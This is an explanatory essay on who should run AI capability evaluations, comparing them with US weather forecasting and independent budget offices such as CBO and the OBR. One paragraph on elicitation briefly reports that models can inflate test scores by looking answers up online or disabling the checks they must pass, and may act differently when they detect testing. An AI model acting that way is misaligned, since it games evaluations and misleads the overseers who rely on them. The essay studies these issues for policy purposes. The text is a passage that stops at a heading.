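# Who should evaluate AI capabilities: government bodies, AI companies or private evaluators

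## What an AI capability evaluation is and which powers can be divided

An AI capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, such as find a flaw in a piece of software or work out why a laboratory procedure failed. The models are mostly large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and then answer questions or carry out tasks. Governments and customers, as well as the firms that build the models, want to know the results because an ability that helps a virologist may also help someone who wants to cause harm.

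Three kinds of organisation now evaluate AI capabilities. AI companies test the models they train. Private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, are non-profits and firms that test models they did not build. Public evaluators, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, are government bodies with their own testers. People disagree about how to divide the work among them.

### One test from start to finish

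SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, created the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test out of concern that a model could coach someone through laboratory work on dangerous microbes. Its questions cover laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. SecureBio also had expert biologists answer questions from their own specialities, and it reports that a score of 31% beats the median expert. So whoever chooses the questions often also chooses the standard for judging a model's score.

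Next, someone has to give the tester access to the model. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer reported on its own model, Beam, so it did not have to negotiate access. An outsider would have needed permission to test Beam before its release.

Then somebody runs the test, which involves judgment. On a related test in the same report, the Virology Capabilities Test, Beam's developer used only the text-only questions and left out the 172 (of 279) that need images. The developer discloses this and warns readers not to treat the result as a score on the whole test, but another tester might have chosen differently.

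Someone must also decide what the scores mean. On the pathogen test, the models scored between 48.3% and 61%, all well above the 31% reference, and Beam scored highest. These results are consistent with two interpretations. One is that any of these models gives better advice on handling pathogens than a typical specialist. The other is that written answers differ greatly from laboratory work, and that holding back Beam alone would achieve little because the five best models scored within one percentage point of each other.

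Finally, someone publishes the result or acts on it. Beam's developer published the scores in its own report. A company can also respond to a worrying score by adding safeguards or delaying a release, and a government with the legal power could order it to do so.

### The five powers

These steps involve five powers: choosing the questions, controlling access, running the tests, judging the results, and publishing or acting on them. An outside body chose the pathogen questions for Beam, while the developer kept control of access, judgement and publication.

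In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write that the leading AI companies largely control what gets assessed, who conducts the tests, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret it. They work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they have a stake in this criticism, but the companies' own account is similar. The *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's joint body, describes a process in which internal teams assess a model and its safeguards, and outsiders confirm or supplement their work "where appropriate".

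Other divisions are possible. Scale AI, a private data and testing firm, announced an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, as the government's testing centre was then called. Under the agreement, the government creates benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and Scale runs them. The developer then chooses whether to share its results with the institute, so the government may never see the results of tests it helped write. Scale says the arrangement saves the government from building its own testing operation.

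A joint exercise among governments in 2025 split the powers in another way. Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing and analysis. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) finds no sign in the published records that Kenya ran a model itself. The lead government ran Kenya's tasks and scored them with its own instruments. The paper therefore distinguishes, within the first power, between contributing questions and deciding what counts as harm and how to mark the answers. The automated marking was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya was well placed to notice the errors in Kiswahili but had little say over the marking. The records do not establish that the division of labour caused the errors, or that Kenya wanted a larger role. National wealth alone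 does not explain the pattern, since Canada also has no documented model runs in these exercises.

### Evaluation, forecast and audit

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, whether or not it would do it in ordinary use. For example, a model that refuses to explain how to culture a virus may still be able to explain it. *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), guidance from a group of ten public bodies, separates capability evaluations from propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way.

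Testers therefore have to draw the ability out, which specialists call elicitation. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, lists its methods: rewording the prompt, adjusting the model's settings, giving it software tools, training it further on the task, and bypassing the safeguards that make it refuse. A tester who does too little of this will underestimate the model. The institute keeps separate sets of questions for practice and for scoring, because too much practice on the scored questions would inflate the result. Models can also inflate a score by looking up the answers online or disabling the checks they are supposed to pass, and some behave differently when the wording reveals that they are being tested.

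A capability forecast is a dated, checkable statement of what AI models will be able to do, such as "By the end of 2027 some model will score above 90% on this test." A claim like "AI will soon transform biology" is too vague to qualify. Evaluations provide the past scores that forecasters extrapolate from. Good evaluations can also show how close a model is to a danger threshold it has not yet crossed, which is why the AI Security Institute wants tests that give partial credit for unfinished work.

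An audit checks a company's claims and practices against a standard, using evidence the public does not have. This definition follows *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes that auditors examine how a company secures its models and makes decisions about safety, as well as the models themselves. Without querying any models, an auditor might find that a company skipped a test it had promised to run or secures its models poorly. Some researchers, though, call almost any outside evaluation an audit.

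### What the evaluator can see

An evaluator with black-box access can only put questions to a model and read its answers. White-box access also lets the evaluator inspect the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and activations (the values it computes on the way to an answer), and train the model further. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes degrees of grey-box access between the two, as well as "outside-the-box" access to documents, training data and the company's internal test results.

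One argument against relying on black-box tests, in which evaluators see only a model's answers, is that nobody can try more than a small fraction of the possible inputs. Evaluators therefore have to guess which inputs matter, and they miss rare failures. They also cannot study the model separately from the filters placed around it. And a developer that knows the test can correct the model's answers on it without fixing the underlying flaw.

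*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favorable to black-box tests, which show how a system behaves in practice and still work after the developer has rebuilt its internals. But it treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor should accept, which is compatible with Casper and colleagues' claim that such access is not enough. Opposition to deeper access has come from industry. Casper and colleagues cite Google's assertion to the European Union in 2021 that there would "always be better methods" than direct access to source code, such as checking inputs and outputs. They call the assertion unsubstantiated.

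Time matters as much as depth. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The institute had earlier said that even its lightest round of testing, which is fully automated, takes one to two weeks including quality checks and a report. Its most thorough round takes several weeks.

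### Four things an assessor needs

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) names four requirements for an assessor, drawn from a study of nine industries. Independence means having no conflict of interest, such as being chosen or paid by the firm being assessed. Resources are staff, money and computing power, and the freedom to move them where they are needed. Competence is skill and experience in the particular kind of test. Access is the ability to get at the evidence, whether that is data, technology, offices or employees.

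Few evaluators have all four. A company's own team has direct access to the model and knows the product better than any outsider could, but its employer profits from reassuring results. A public body is accountable to the public and may have legal mandates and security clearances that give it access, but its budget is hard to change and it tends to build expertise only when voters care about the subject. A firm hired by the company can grow and adapt quickly, but it has a reason to please the company because it wants to be hired again.

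*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) bluntly describes the same dilemma, arguing that companies cannot credibly evaluate their own products, while regulators can demand evaluations but rarely have the expertise to design them. The paper proposes its own method as the remedy, which is some reason to suspect that it slightly overstates the gap. Public bodies can hire experts, as the British one has.

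Acquiring one of the four can reduce another. An evaluator that needs an invitation to get access has a reason to avoid findings that would keep it from being invited again, even if nobody at the company says so. Competence raises a similar problem because many people who know how to test these models have worked for the companies that make them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a waiting period for anyone who moves between a company and an auditor, in either direction.

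Money alone does not make an evaluator independent. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects, one of which, a fetal ultrasound study led from Barcelona, ran its analysis on a single consumer-grade graphics card. African hospitals supplied scans but did not design or conduct the evaluation. Adan and colleagues point to expertise, institutional capacity and authority over the work as the obstacles; expensive hardware was evidently not one. Across the twelve projects, teams that designed their own tests but did not control the computing, data, funding and model access behind them achieved partial independence at most. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definitions, and twelve cases is a small sample.

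### Accuracy, trust and legitimacy

An assessor can be accurate without being trusted, and even a trusted assessor may lack legitimacy, meaning the standing to decide. Even if Beam's 61% is exactly right, a sceptical outsider has only the developer's word for it, and nobody has to act on the number. Fair grading would therefore not remove the problem that Rumman Chowdhury, head of the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, raises in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, which is that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

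People can also trust evaluators that have no track record. Kalkar and colleagues report that 67% of Americans in a 2025 survey had a positive impression of independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that a government licenses to assess AI. The survey was by Fathom, a group that promotes these organisations. No state had yet licensed one, so none had issued a verdict or had the authority to do so.

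Legitimacy is an accepted right to give the verdict that others must act on. A tax office still has legitimacy when it overvalues a house. The owner may think the office is incompetent, but still owes the bill until an appeal succeeds.

The AI Security Institute attributes legitimacy to independence and the lack of conflicts of interest, while Brundage and colleagues propose a body to oversee auditors that would get its legitimacy from government approval of its standards. Government approval seems the better basis for any verdict that can stop a product from going on sale, because an assessor's independence gives people a reason to believe it but does not oblige a company to obey it.

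### Findings that nobody may ever check

Forecasters have an advantage over evaluators because their predictions can be checked once the date arrives. If someone predicts that a model will pass a certain test by December, anyone can check in January whether it did. Over many predictions, the forecaster builds a record that strangers can use to judge the forecaster's reliability without knowing anything about the method.

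A finding that a model is dangerous can be checked too, at least in principle, because one successful demonstration is enough. A finding that a model is *not* dangerous is harder to confirm, because the evaluator has observed only that these testers, with these methods and in the time they had, did not get the model to do the dangerous thing. Charnock and colleagues call an undetected dangerous ability a false negative, and most false negatives would stay hidden for a long time. Perhaps nobody with bad intentions tries, or the safeguards hold, or somebody succeeds and investigators never trace the help back to the model. Years without a disaster are therefore weak evidence that the evaluator was right. A later team with better methods may expose the mistake, but by then the company may have replaced the model.

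An evaluator who reports that a model is safe therefore needs more trust from outsiders. They have no scorecard to check, so they must judge the evaluation by who chose the questions, how much access the testers had and how hard they tried. The AI Security Institute tries to make its procedure easier to defend by settling its methods, its scoring rules and a draft of its report before it receives the model. But it says it has a long way to go before it could claim to find the most that a determined user could get a system to do, and that the science is too young for any independent evaluator to certify a model as safe.

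## Weather forecasts: public data, commercial forecasts and official warnings

Anyone who keeps a copy of a weather forecast can check within days whether it was right. In the United States, government and commercial forecasters have also worked from much the same data for decades, so researchers can compare them.

The US government pays for the costly shared parts of weather forecasting. The National Weather Service, part of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), collects observations, runs computer models of the atmosphere, and issues public forecasts and warnings. Companies turn this material into products for particular customers, such as a rain forecast for a television audience or a temperature forecast for an electricity utility. Some also run their own instruments and models. *NAO 216-112*, the partnership policy NOAA adopted in 2006, commits the agency to giving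 everyone its observations, model results and forecasts "at the lowest possible cost to users".

A new company can therefore sell forecasts without launching a satellite, but it has to compete with an agency that gives the public free forecasts.

### Who may give forecasts away

The National Weather Service first wrote down how it would divide work with private companies in its *1991 Policy Statement on the Weather Service/Private Sector Roles* (1991), which it drafted with the privatisation branch of the White House budget office. The agency kept responsibility for data collection, models, core forecasts, and warnings of severe weather, floods, hurricanes and tsunamis. It promised not to compete with companies on any service they provided or could provide, unless a law required it to.

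The words "can be provided" caused the problem, because a company with the government's data can provide almost any forecast, including the everyday ones that the agency was also promising to issue to the public. In 2003 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, called this kind of rule "untenable" in its report *Fair Weather*. The report's main conclusion, which NOAA quotes, was that the government should stop drawing detailed boundaries between public and private forecasters and improve how they deal with each other.

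NOAA took the advice. In December 2004, after receiving 1,473 public comments, it replaced the 1991 statement with a policy that called for consultation but did not forbid competition. Government Executive's *NOAA pledges to better disseminate weather information* (2004) described the agency as under pressure from companies that thought it did too much and users who thought it did too little.

In April 2005 Rick Santorum, a Republican senator from Pennsylvania, introduced the *National Weather Services Duties Act of 2005*, which would have turned the old promise into law. The government could not have offered any product that companies did or could provide, except severe weather forecasts and warnings, products it found companies unwilling or unable to provide, and those needed to meet obligations under aviation treaties. It would also have had to release its data through portals designed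 for bulk use by commercial providers. Santorum's state had at least 14 commercial weather companies, according to ABC News' *Storm Brewing Over Weather Service Access* (2005), among them AccuWeather, one of the best known in the industry.

Barry Lee Myers, an AccuWeather executive, argued that utilities pay for other industries' services and asked why they should get special weather information for free. His complaint is reasonable, since a forecast made for one utility mostly benefits that utility. Nextgov's *Santorum* (2005) reports that supporters of the bill also thought the weather service was spending too much money copying commercial products. But the bill went well beyond special requests from utilities. It listed core forecasts among the agency's duties but exempted only severe weather products from the ban, which left it unclear whether the ban covered ordinary daily forecasts.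 Myers himself said he did not object to the agency putting its information on the internet. Opponents complained that taxpayers would have to pay twice for the same data.

The bill did not become law. Meanwhile, NOAA proposed a milder concession to the companies, new wording that recognised their role, and asked for comments. Of the 139 comments it received, 119 opposed restricting or privatising its services, though people who write to an agency are not a representative sample of the public.

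The final policy, of January 2006, favours "cooperation, not competition" and commits NOAA to avoiding duplication in areas unrelated to its mission. One commenter had asked how any information that NOAA collects could be unrelated to its mission, and the final wording does not resolve this. The policy gives companies some procedural rights but no veto. NOAA must normally give notice and invite comments before a significant change, it must hear complaints, and it may not offer one firm a service that it could not also offer to similar firms.

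### How to score a probability

A forecast of a 20% chance of rain can be judged only together with many others like it, because either outcome on a single day is consistent with it. If a forecaster says 20% on ten days and it rains on two of them, the forecasts were well calibrated, meaning it rained as often as predicted. If it rains on five, the forecasts were too low.

Besides being calibrated, a good forecaster gives higher probabilities on days when it rains than on days when it doesn't. In a city where it rains on one day in five, someone who says 20% every morning is perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing a day for a picnic.

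The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, takes account of both. For each day, write 1 if it rained and 0 if it stayed dry, subtract that number from the stated probability, and square the difference. The Brier score is the average of the squares, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. For the ten days at 20%, with two wet days, the sum goes as follows:

- Each wet day contributes (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64.
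- Each dry day contributes (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04.
- The average is (2 × 0.64 + 8 × 0.04) / 10 = 0.16.

A second forecaster who said 60% on the two wet days and 10% on the eight dry ones would score (2 × 0.16 + 8 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.04, which is much better. Researchers often convert this into a skill score, the percentage improvement over always forecasting the average frequency of rain. That baseline scores 0.16 here, so the second forecaster has a skill of 75% and the first has none. Negative skill means that users would have done better with the average frequency.

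The Brier score also penalizes exaggeration. If the real chance of rain is 5%, a forecaster who says 5% can expect a score of about 0.048, while one who says 20% can expect a worse score of 0.07. Forecasters therefore get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

Ten days are far too few to judge a forecaster. If the chance of rain really is 20% each day and the days are independent, all ten will be dry about 11% of the time. Checking a forecaster properly takes thousands of forecasts.

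### The Weather Channel's wet bias

*Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared The Weather Channel's forecasts with the government's hourly rainfall records. The Weather Channel, a cable network and website that reached most American homes with cable television, did not archive its forecasts, so Bickel and Kim copied them from the website every day from November 2004 to January 2006. They started with one location in each state and dropped eight where the nearest suitable weather station was too far away. That left 42 locations and 169,163 forecasts, made between zero and nine days ahead.

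When The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. The company made this forecast 4,930 times, so it should have rained nearly 1,000 times, but it rained about 270 times. Chance cannot explain this gap. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, Bickel and Kim's formula gives a 99% chance that it would have rained between about 18.5% and 21.5% of the time. The formula assumes that the forecasts are independent, which they are not when one storm crosses several cities, but no plausible correction would widen the range enough to include 5.5%.

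The exaggeration was greatest when the stated chance of rain was low. Near-term forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated. Across all same-day forecasts, the average stated chance was 23.2% and it rained 18% of the time, an excess of about five percentage points. From April to September the excess was 8.6 points. On average, the forecasts overstated the chance of rain at every range except seven days ahead.

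The best-known explanation is commercial. Nate Silver, a statistician and journalist, gave it in the *New York Times Magazine* in 2012, in a passage reproduced in *tut tut tut looks like rain* (Sharp, 2012). He wrote that people don't mind a sunny day after a forecast of rain, but blame the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic. He quoted Bruce Rose, a former vice president of The Weather Channel, who said that with no bias towards rain "we'd probably be in trouble". Silver also wrote that "for years" it had rained about 5% of the time when the channel forecast a 20% chance. Bickel and Kim's figure is close to his, but covers only fourteen months.

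Bickel and Kim's study, which Rose had helped with, gives a different explanation. The company's forecasters changed a description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than typing in probabilities. Software then made the smallest changes to the numbers that would fit the new description. Any chance up to 29% counted as dry, so the software apparently treated 5% and 20% as nearly the same.

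Both explanations could be true, since a company whose viewers liked the bias had little reason to repair the software. We cannot tell from the rainfall records which mattered more. The company's habit of avoiding forecasts of a 50% chance of rain is better evidence of deliberate distortion. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, write that the company did this on purpose because it believed users would take 50% for an admission of ignorance. But it rained only about a fifth of the time, so a 50% forecast would have meant that rain was more than twice as likely as usual. The company's forecasts for eight days ahead clustered at 0% and 60% instead, which made them less accurate.

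### Public and commercial forecasts compared

The 2011 study also tested the weather service itself, along with a second company, CustomWeather. It covers almost 13 million forecasts for 734 weather stations between November 2008 and October 2010. These are the skill scores of the weather service and The Weather Channel:

| Days ahead | Weather service, October–March | The Weather Channel, October–March | Weather service, April–September | The Weather Channel, April–September |
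|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.9% | 42.0% | 35.8% | 33.0% |
| 2 | 40.9% | 36.9% | 29.5% | 27.8% |
| 3 | 32.9% | 26.9% | 22.3% | 19.9% |

The weather service scored higher in every row. Differences in how the two define a day gave it some help. On the West Coast, its forecast period began three hours earlier than The Weather Channel's, so it was forecasting less far ahead. But the periods matched exactly in the Northeast, and the weather service still did better there. The Weather Channel had the greatest disadvantage in the West, yet it did better than the weather service there at one and two days ahead in the cooler months. Timing therefore does not account for the overall result. Bickel and colleagues conclude that in most cases The Weather Channel added no skill to the government's forecasts.

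Most of the weather service's probabilities failed the test for good calibration, and they were too low on average, by six percentage points for forecasts three days ahead in the warmer months. Part of this may come from the study's method, because the agency usually leaves a 10% chance off its web page and the researchers counted a blank as 0%. The Weather Channel's summer bias had nearly disappeared. Its forecasts for one day ahead overstated the chance of precipitation by 0.6 points on average, compared with 6.4 points in the first study. The two studies cover different places as well as different years, so this does not prove that the company corrected the bias after outsiders found it.

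Commercial forecasts can be useful even when they are less accurate. In the West, The Weather Channel's forecasts covered 7 am to 7 pm, which is more useful to most people than the weather service's 4 am to 4 pm. It also offered forecasts up to nine days ahead, although those for the eighth and ninth days had negative skill, meaning they did worse than a baseline forecast. CustomWeather's rain forecasts covered a full 24 hours, so they can't be ranked directly against the others, but its forecasters could usually distinguish between chances of rain that differed by one percentage point.

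In an earlier study, *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media*, Brooks, Witt and Eilts (1997) compared about a year of Oklahoma City forecasts from the weather service and the main local media, and found no clear winner. Their study covered only one city, and the later study is much larger. Even so, which forecast is best depends on which days and places a user cares about, and how far ahead they need to look.

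### Staff losses and private AI models

Commercial forecasters rely on data from the public weather service, which lost several hundred employees in 2025 and later received permission to replace many of them. If an office has too few people to launch its weather balloons, every forecaster who uses the measurements, public or commercial, has less data.

Google, Nvidia and other companies now build AI weather models, which learn from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of atmospheric physics. These models make private forecasters less dependent on government supercomputers, but the models still need weather observations. They learn from records that governments largely paid for, and they need current measurements to start each forecast.

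### Open records and one official voice

Bickel and Kim could expose the wet bias without anyone's permission because The Weather Channel published its forecasts and the government published hourly rainfall. Each day's weather tested a forecast, whereas a budget forecaster may have to wait years for a comparable test. Rose's help made the results easier to interpret, but the company could not have prevented the study by refusing to cooperate. It might have been able to if it had been the only source of rainfall records. Bickel and Kim had planned to use the company's own records until they discovered that these gave only daily totals, while the forecasts were for daytime hours.

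When a hurricane is approaching, people have to decide quickly whether to leave, and conflicting warnings could lead them to wait, even if every forecaster has a good record. In 1991 the National Weather Service therefore declared itself the single "official" voice for warnings of life-threatening weather. One commenter objected that this might restrict free speech. The agency answered that companies could comment on its warnings as long as the public could tell the comments from the warning itself.

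The weather service had this role long before anyone compared 13 million forecasts, so it did not get the role by scoring higher than its competitors, and The Weather Channel would not have gained it by ranking first. NOAA has since replaced the 1991 statement, but it still issues warnings and regards protecting life and property as its core responsibility. Even Santorum's bill, which would have taken much else away from the agency, left it in charge of severe weather warnings.

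## Budget forecasts: independent public offices and private forecasters

A government that plans a budget needs a forecast of the economy, because faster growth brings in more tax and reduces spending on benefits. In many countries the finance ministry makes this forecast, which gives it a conflict of interest. If it predicts strong growth, it can show the deficit shrinking without tax rises or spending cuts, so ministers can put those off. An election may take place before anyone can prove the forecast wrong.

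### Optimism in official forecasts

Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, compared the forecasts of 33 governments with what happened later. Twenty-six of the countries are European, because the euro's budget rules led governments there to publish forecasts. The others are Australia, Canada, Chile, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa and the United States. On average the forecasts were too optimistic, and more so the further ahead they looked:

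| Years ahead | Budget balance too optimistic by | Economic growth too optimistic by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% of GDP | 0.4 percentage points |
| 2 | 0.8% of GDP | 1.1 percentage points |
| 3 | 1.5% of GDP | 1.8 percentage points |

The average error in these forecasts grew at longer range. An unbiased forecaster also makes larger errors further ahead, but they roughly cancel out because they are too high about as often as too low. Frankel suggests that greater uncertainty leaves more room for wishful thinking. The American and British forecasts for three years ahead were too optimistic by about 3% of GDP, roughly the size of the two countries' deficits, which means both governments kept predicting that the deficit would disappear. Forecasts in Canada, New Zealand and South Africa were too pessimistic on average.

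Optimism about growth explains much of the optimism about budgets. Frankel found that when growth fell one percentage point short of the forecast, the budget balance fell short by about half a percent of GDP. Three-year growth forecasts that were 1.8 points too high would therefore account for about 0.9 points of the 1.5-point error in budget forecasts. Some of the rest may come from governments spending more than they had planned. The bias was worse in both booms and slumps, because forecasters expected booms to last and slumps to end quickly.

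A strict budget rule made the forecasts worse. Euro countries had promised to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP, and they could comply on paper by changing their forecasts. Their two-year budget forecasts were too optimistic, by about 0.9% of GDP more than other countries' forecasts. At one and three years, the gap was smaller and could be due to chance. *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, a follow-up to Frankel's study, reports that most euro countries with deficits above the limit kept forecasting deficits below it every year until the 2010 crisis.

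To remove this temptation, Chile has since 2000 required its government to set a target for the structural budget balance, which is the balance after adjusting for the state of the economy and the price of copper, the country's main export. The government may run a larger deficit than the target allows only if output is below its long-run trend or copper is below its medium-term price. Two panels of outside experts make those judgements each year. Politicians still decide on taxes and spending, but they cannot excuse a deficit by declaring that copper is unusually cheap.

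Frankel credits the panels with keeping Chile's forecasts from being too optimistic. On average, its one-year forecasts were too pessimistic, by 0.8 percentage points for growth and 1.4% of GDP for the budget. But these averages cover 1977 to 2009, and most of those years came before the panels existed. Better evidence for the panels is that Chile saved much of its income from the copper boom of 2003 to 2008, despite heavy pressure on the government to spend it.

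### How the law protects two forecasting offices

The United States and the United Kingdom went further than Chile and set up whole offices outside the finance ministry. The US Congress created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in 1974, during a dispute with President Nixon, who was refusing to spend money that Congress had approved. CBO forecasts the economy and the budget, and estimates what proposed laws would cost. The UK government set up the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) in 2010. The OBR makes the official forecasts and judges whether the government is on course to meet its own budget targets.

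The leaders of the two chambers of Congress appoint CBO's director for a four-year term, and the law requires them to ignore party affiliation. The president has no say, but either chamber can remove the director by passing a resolution, which takes only a bare majority. CBO is therefore well protected from the president and less so from Congress. In the UK, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, who runs the finance ministry, chooses the OBR's chair, but the House of Commons Treasury Committee, made up of MPs from several parties, must consent to the appointment and to any dismissal.

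Funding is a weaker point for both offices. CBO has to ask Congress for its budget every year. A House hearing on its request in March 2026 also gave members a chance to raise complaints about its work (CBO, 2026). The OBR gets its money from the Treasury, the ministry whose plans it assesses.

US agencies must give CBO the data it needs unless another law forbids it, and the OBR has a right to any government information it reasonably requires. Outside evaluators of AI models, by contrast, mostly get access only when invited.

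British law also requires the OBR to assess the accuracy of its past forecasts at least once a year. The OBR released its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) with spreadsheets of the results and databases on its economic and fiscal models. CBO publishes similar material, largely in response to interest from Congress. In 2025 it released 51 data files and the computer code for some of its models, and it answered 37 written questions from members after hearings. But it keeps its work on unpublished bills confidential so that members can try out ideas in private.

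Politicians still have a good deal of power over what budget offices are asked to estimate. CBO normally assumes that current law will continue, so Congress has made tax cuts look cheaper by giving them expiry dates that their supporters did not intend to keep. In 2025 the Senate measured its tax bill against a baseline that treated expiring tax cuts as permanent, so extending them counted as costing nothing. CBO could not choose the Senate's baseline, but it showed the public the difference by also publishing an estimate on the usual basis, in which the bill added more than $3 trillion to deficits over ten years.

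### CBO's errors compared with private forecasts

CBO regularly compares its economic forecasts with those of the president's administration and the Blue Chip consensus, an average of about 50 private forecasts. The table gives root mean square errors from the review by CBO (2023). This measure is the square root of the average squared error, so large errors count heavily. Lower values mean more accurate forecasts.

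| Forecast | Years ahead | CBO | Administration | Blue Chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | 2 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Economic growth | 5 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Unemployment rate | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Unemployment rate | 5 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Consumer price inflation | 2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Consumer price inflation | 5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Ten-year interest rate | 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
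| Ten-year interest rate | 5 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

Each figure is in percentage points and covers the two- or five-year average. CBO did about as well as the private consensus. Across the ten measures in the review, CBO was more accurate than the administration about two-thirds of the time and equally accurate otherwise. Ten years earlier, CBO (2013) had found CBO, the administration and the private consensus about equally accurate. The latest edition, CBO (2025), adds the Survey of Professional Forecasters as a fourth set of forecasts.

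The differences between the forecasters are too small to support a firm ranking. The five-year growth forecasts began in 40 different years, but they overlap and cover fewer than nine separate five-year periods. The administration is also forecasting something different, because it assumes that Congress will adopt the president's policies. CBO is evaluating its own forecasts, although it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculations.

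The direction of the errors is more revealing than their size. Over five years the administration overestimated annual growth by 0.5 percentage points on average, compared with 0.2 for CBO and 0.1 for Blue Chip. Frankel found the same kind of optimism elsewhere. But the administration did better on ten-year interest rates, which it overestimated by 0.5 points, compared with 0.9 for CBO and 1.0 for Blue Chip. A low interest rate forecast also makes future deficits look smaller, so the administration may have been optimistic here too, and lucky that rates fell for most of the period.

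CBO's authority comes mainly from Congress, which created it to give both parties a common set of numbers and uses its estimates to enforce budget rules. That authority cannot come from superior accuracy if about 50 private forecasters can match CBO on average. But private forecasters have little reason to estimate the cost of every bill before a vote. Their forecasts are still a useful check, because an official forecaster whose numbers differ greatly from theirs needs to explain why.

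The administration forecasts much faster growth than CBO. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) puts growth at an average of 1.8% a year from 2027, while the White House's *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (2026) projects 3.0% a year over the eleven-year budget period. After ten years at the higher rate, the economy would be about 12% larger than at the lower one. When CBO and the administration disagreed in September 2025, outside forecasters were closer to CBO, according to *CBO Releases Economic Projections From 2025 to 2028* by CRFB, a Washington budget watchdog. That does not prove CBO right, since forecasters often make the same mistake.

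CBO's cost estimates are harder to check than its economic forecasts, because nobody learns what a failed bill would have cost or how the economy would have developed without a bill that passed. OpenTheBooks, a campaign group, concedes that CBO's routine forecasts have been generally accurate, but repeats the charge that it underestimates the cost of Democratic programmes and exaggerates the harm from Republican tax cuts. A good record on growth and inflation is not enough to determine whether that charge is true.

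### Do independent offices reduce the bias?

Frankel and Jesse Schreger found in 2013 that official forecasts were less biased in euro area countries where an independent institution provided forecasts. A study that Frankel cites also found realistic growth forecasts in the Netherlands, which has long left them to a separate economics agency, but it attributed this partly to cautious budget rules.

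These comparisons have a selection problem. A government willing to hear bad news is more likely to create an independent forecaster, and its forecasts might have been honest anyway. Countries may also create such offices after unusually bad forecasts, in which case the next few years would probably look better with or without a new office. Frankel's sample is also selective, because it includes only governments open enough to publish their forecasts. He avoids drawing conclusions about commodity exporters for this reason, but Chile, his main success story, is one of them.

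Independent forecasters also make large mistakes. Frankel blames the White House's 2001 forecast of nearly $5 trillion in surpluses over ten years for helping to win support for tax cuts, but CBO had projected $5.6 trillion in January of that year. The OBR spent much of the 2010s predicting a recovery in productivity growth that did not come. An independent office has less reason to flatter the government, but it is no better than a private forecaster at predicting recessions. On balance the evidence favours independent offices, mostly because finance ministries have a plain motive for optimism and the bias is widespread, but it is uncertain how much of that bias independent offices remove.

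### The dismissal of the US labour statistics chief

The Bureau of Labor Statistics measures US employment and prices. CBO and others use its figures to check how accurate their forecasts were, much as researchers used the government's rainfall records to check The Weather Channel's.

On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that the US economy had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and cut its estimates for May and June by a total of 258,000. The bureau routinely revises its estimates because some employers answer its survey late. Hours after the report, President Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer. He claimed that the figures were rigged but offered no evidence. The Senate had confirmed her by 86 votes to 8 for a four-year term, but the law allows the president to remove a commissioner early. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the job in his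 first term, called the dismissal groundless.

The bureau's statisticians kept working much as before. Their next report, under an acting commissioner from the bureau's own staff, was even worse for the president. It showed 22,000 new jobs in August and revised June's figure to a loss of 13,000. Trump nominated E. J. Antoni, a conservative economist who had attacked the bureau's figures, then withdrew the nomination after resistance in the Senate.

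So the fixed term gave McEntarfer no protection, but the staff's routines and the need for Senate approval gave the bureau some. It is reassuring that the bureau published an unfavourable report after her dismissal, but one report cannot show how a future commissioner will behave, knowing what happened to McEntarfer. The president could not have dismissed CBO's director in the same way. In September 2025 CBO forecast that the president's tariffs, immigration policy and tax law would raise unemployment and inflation that year (Hussein 2025, *CBO slashes economic growth forecast for 2025*). Its director kept his job. The government's AI testing centre has less protection than CBO because it is part of the Commerce Department, which answers to the president.

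### The early release of the UK forecast

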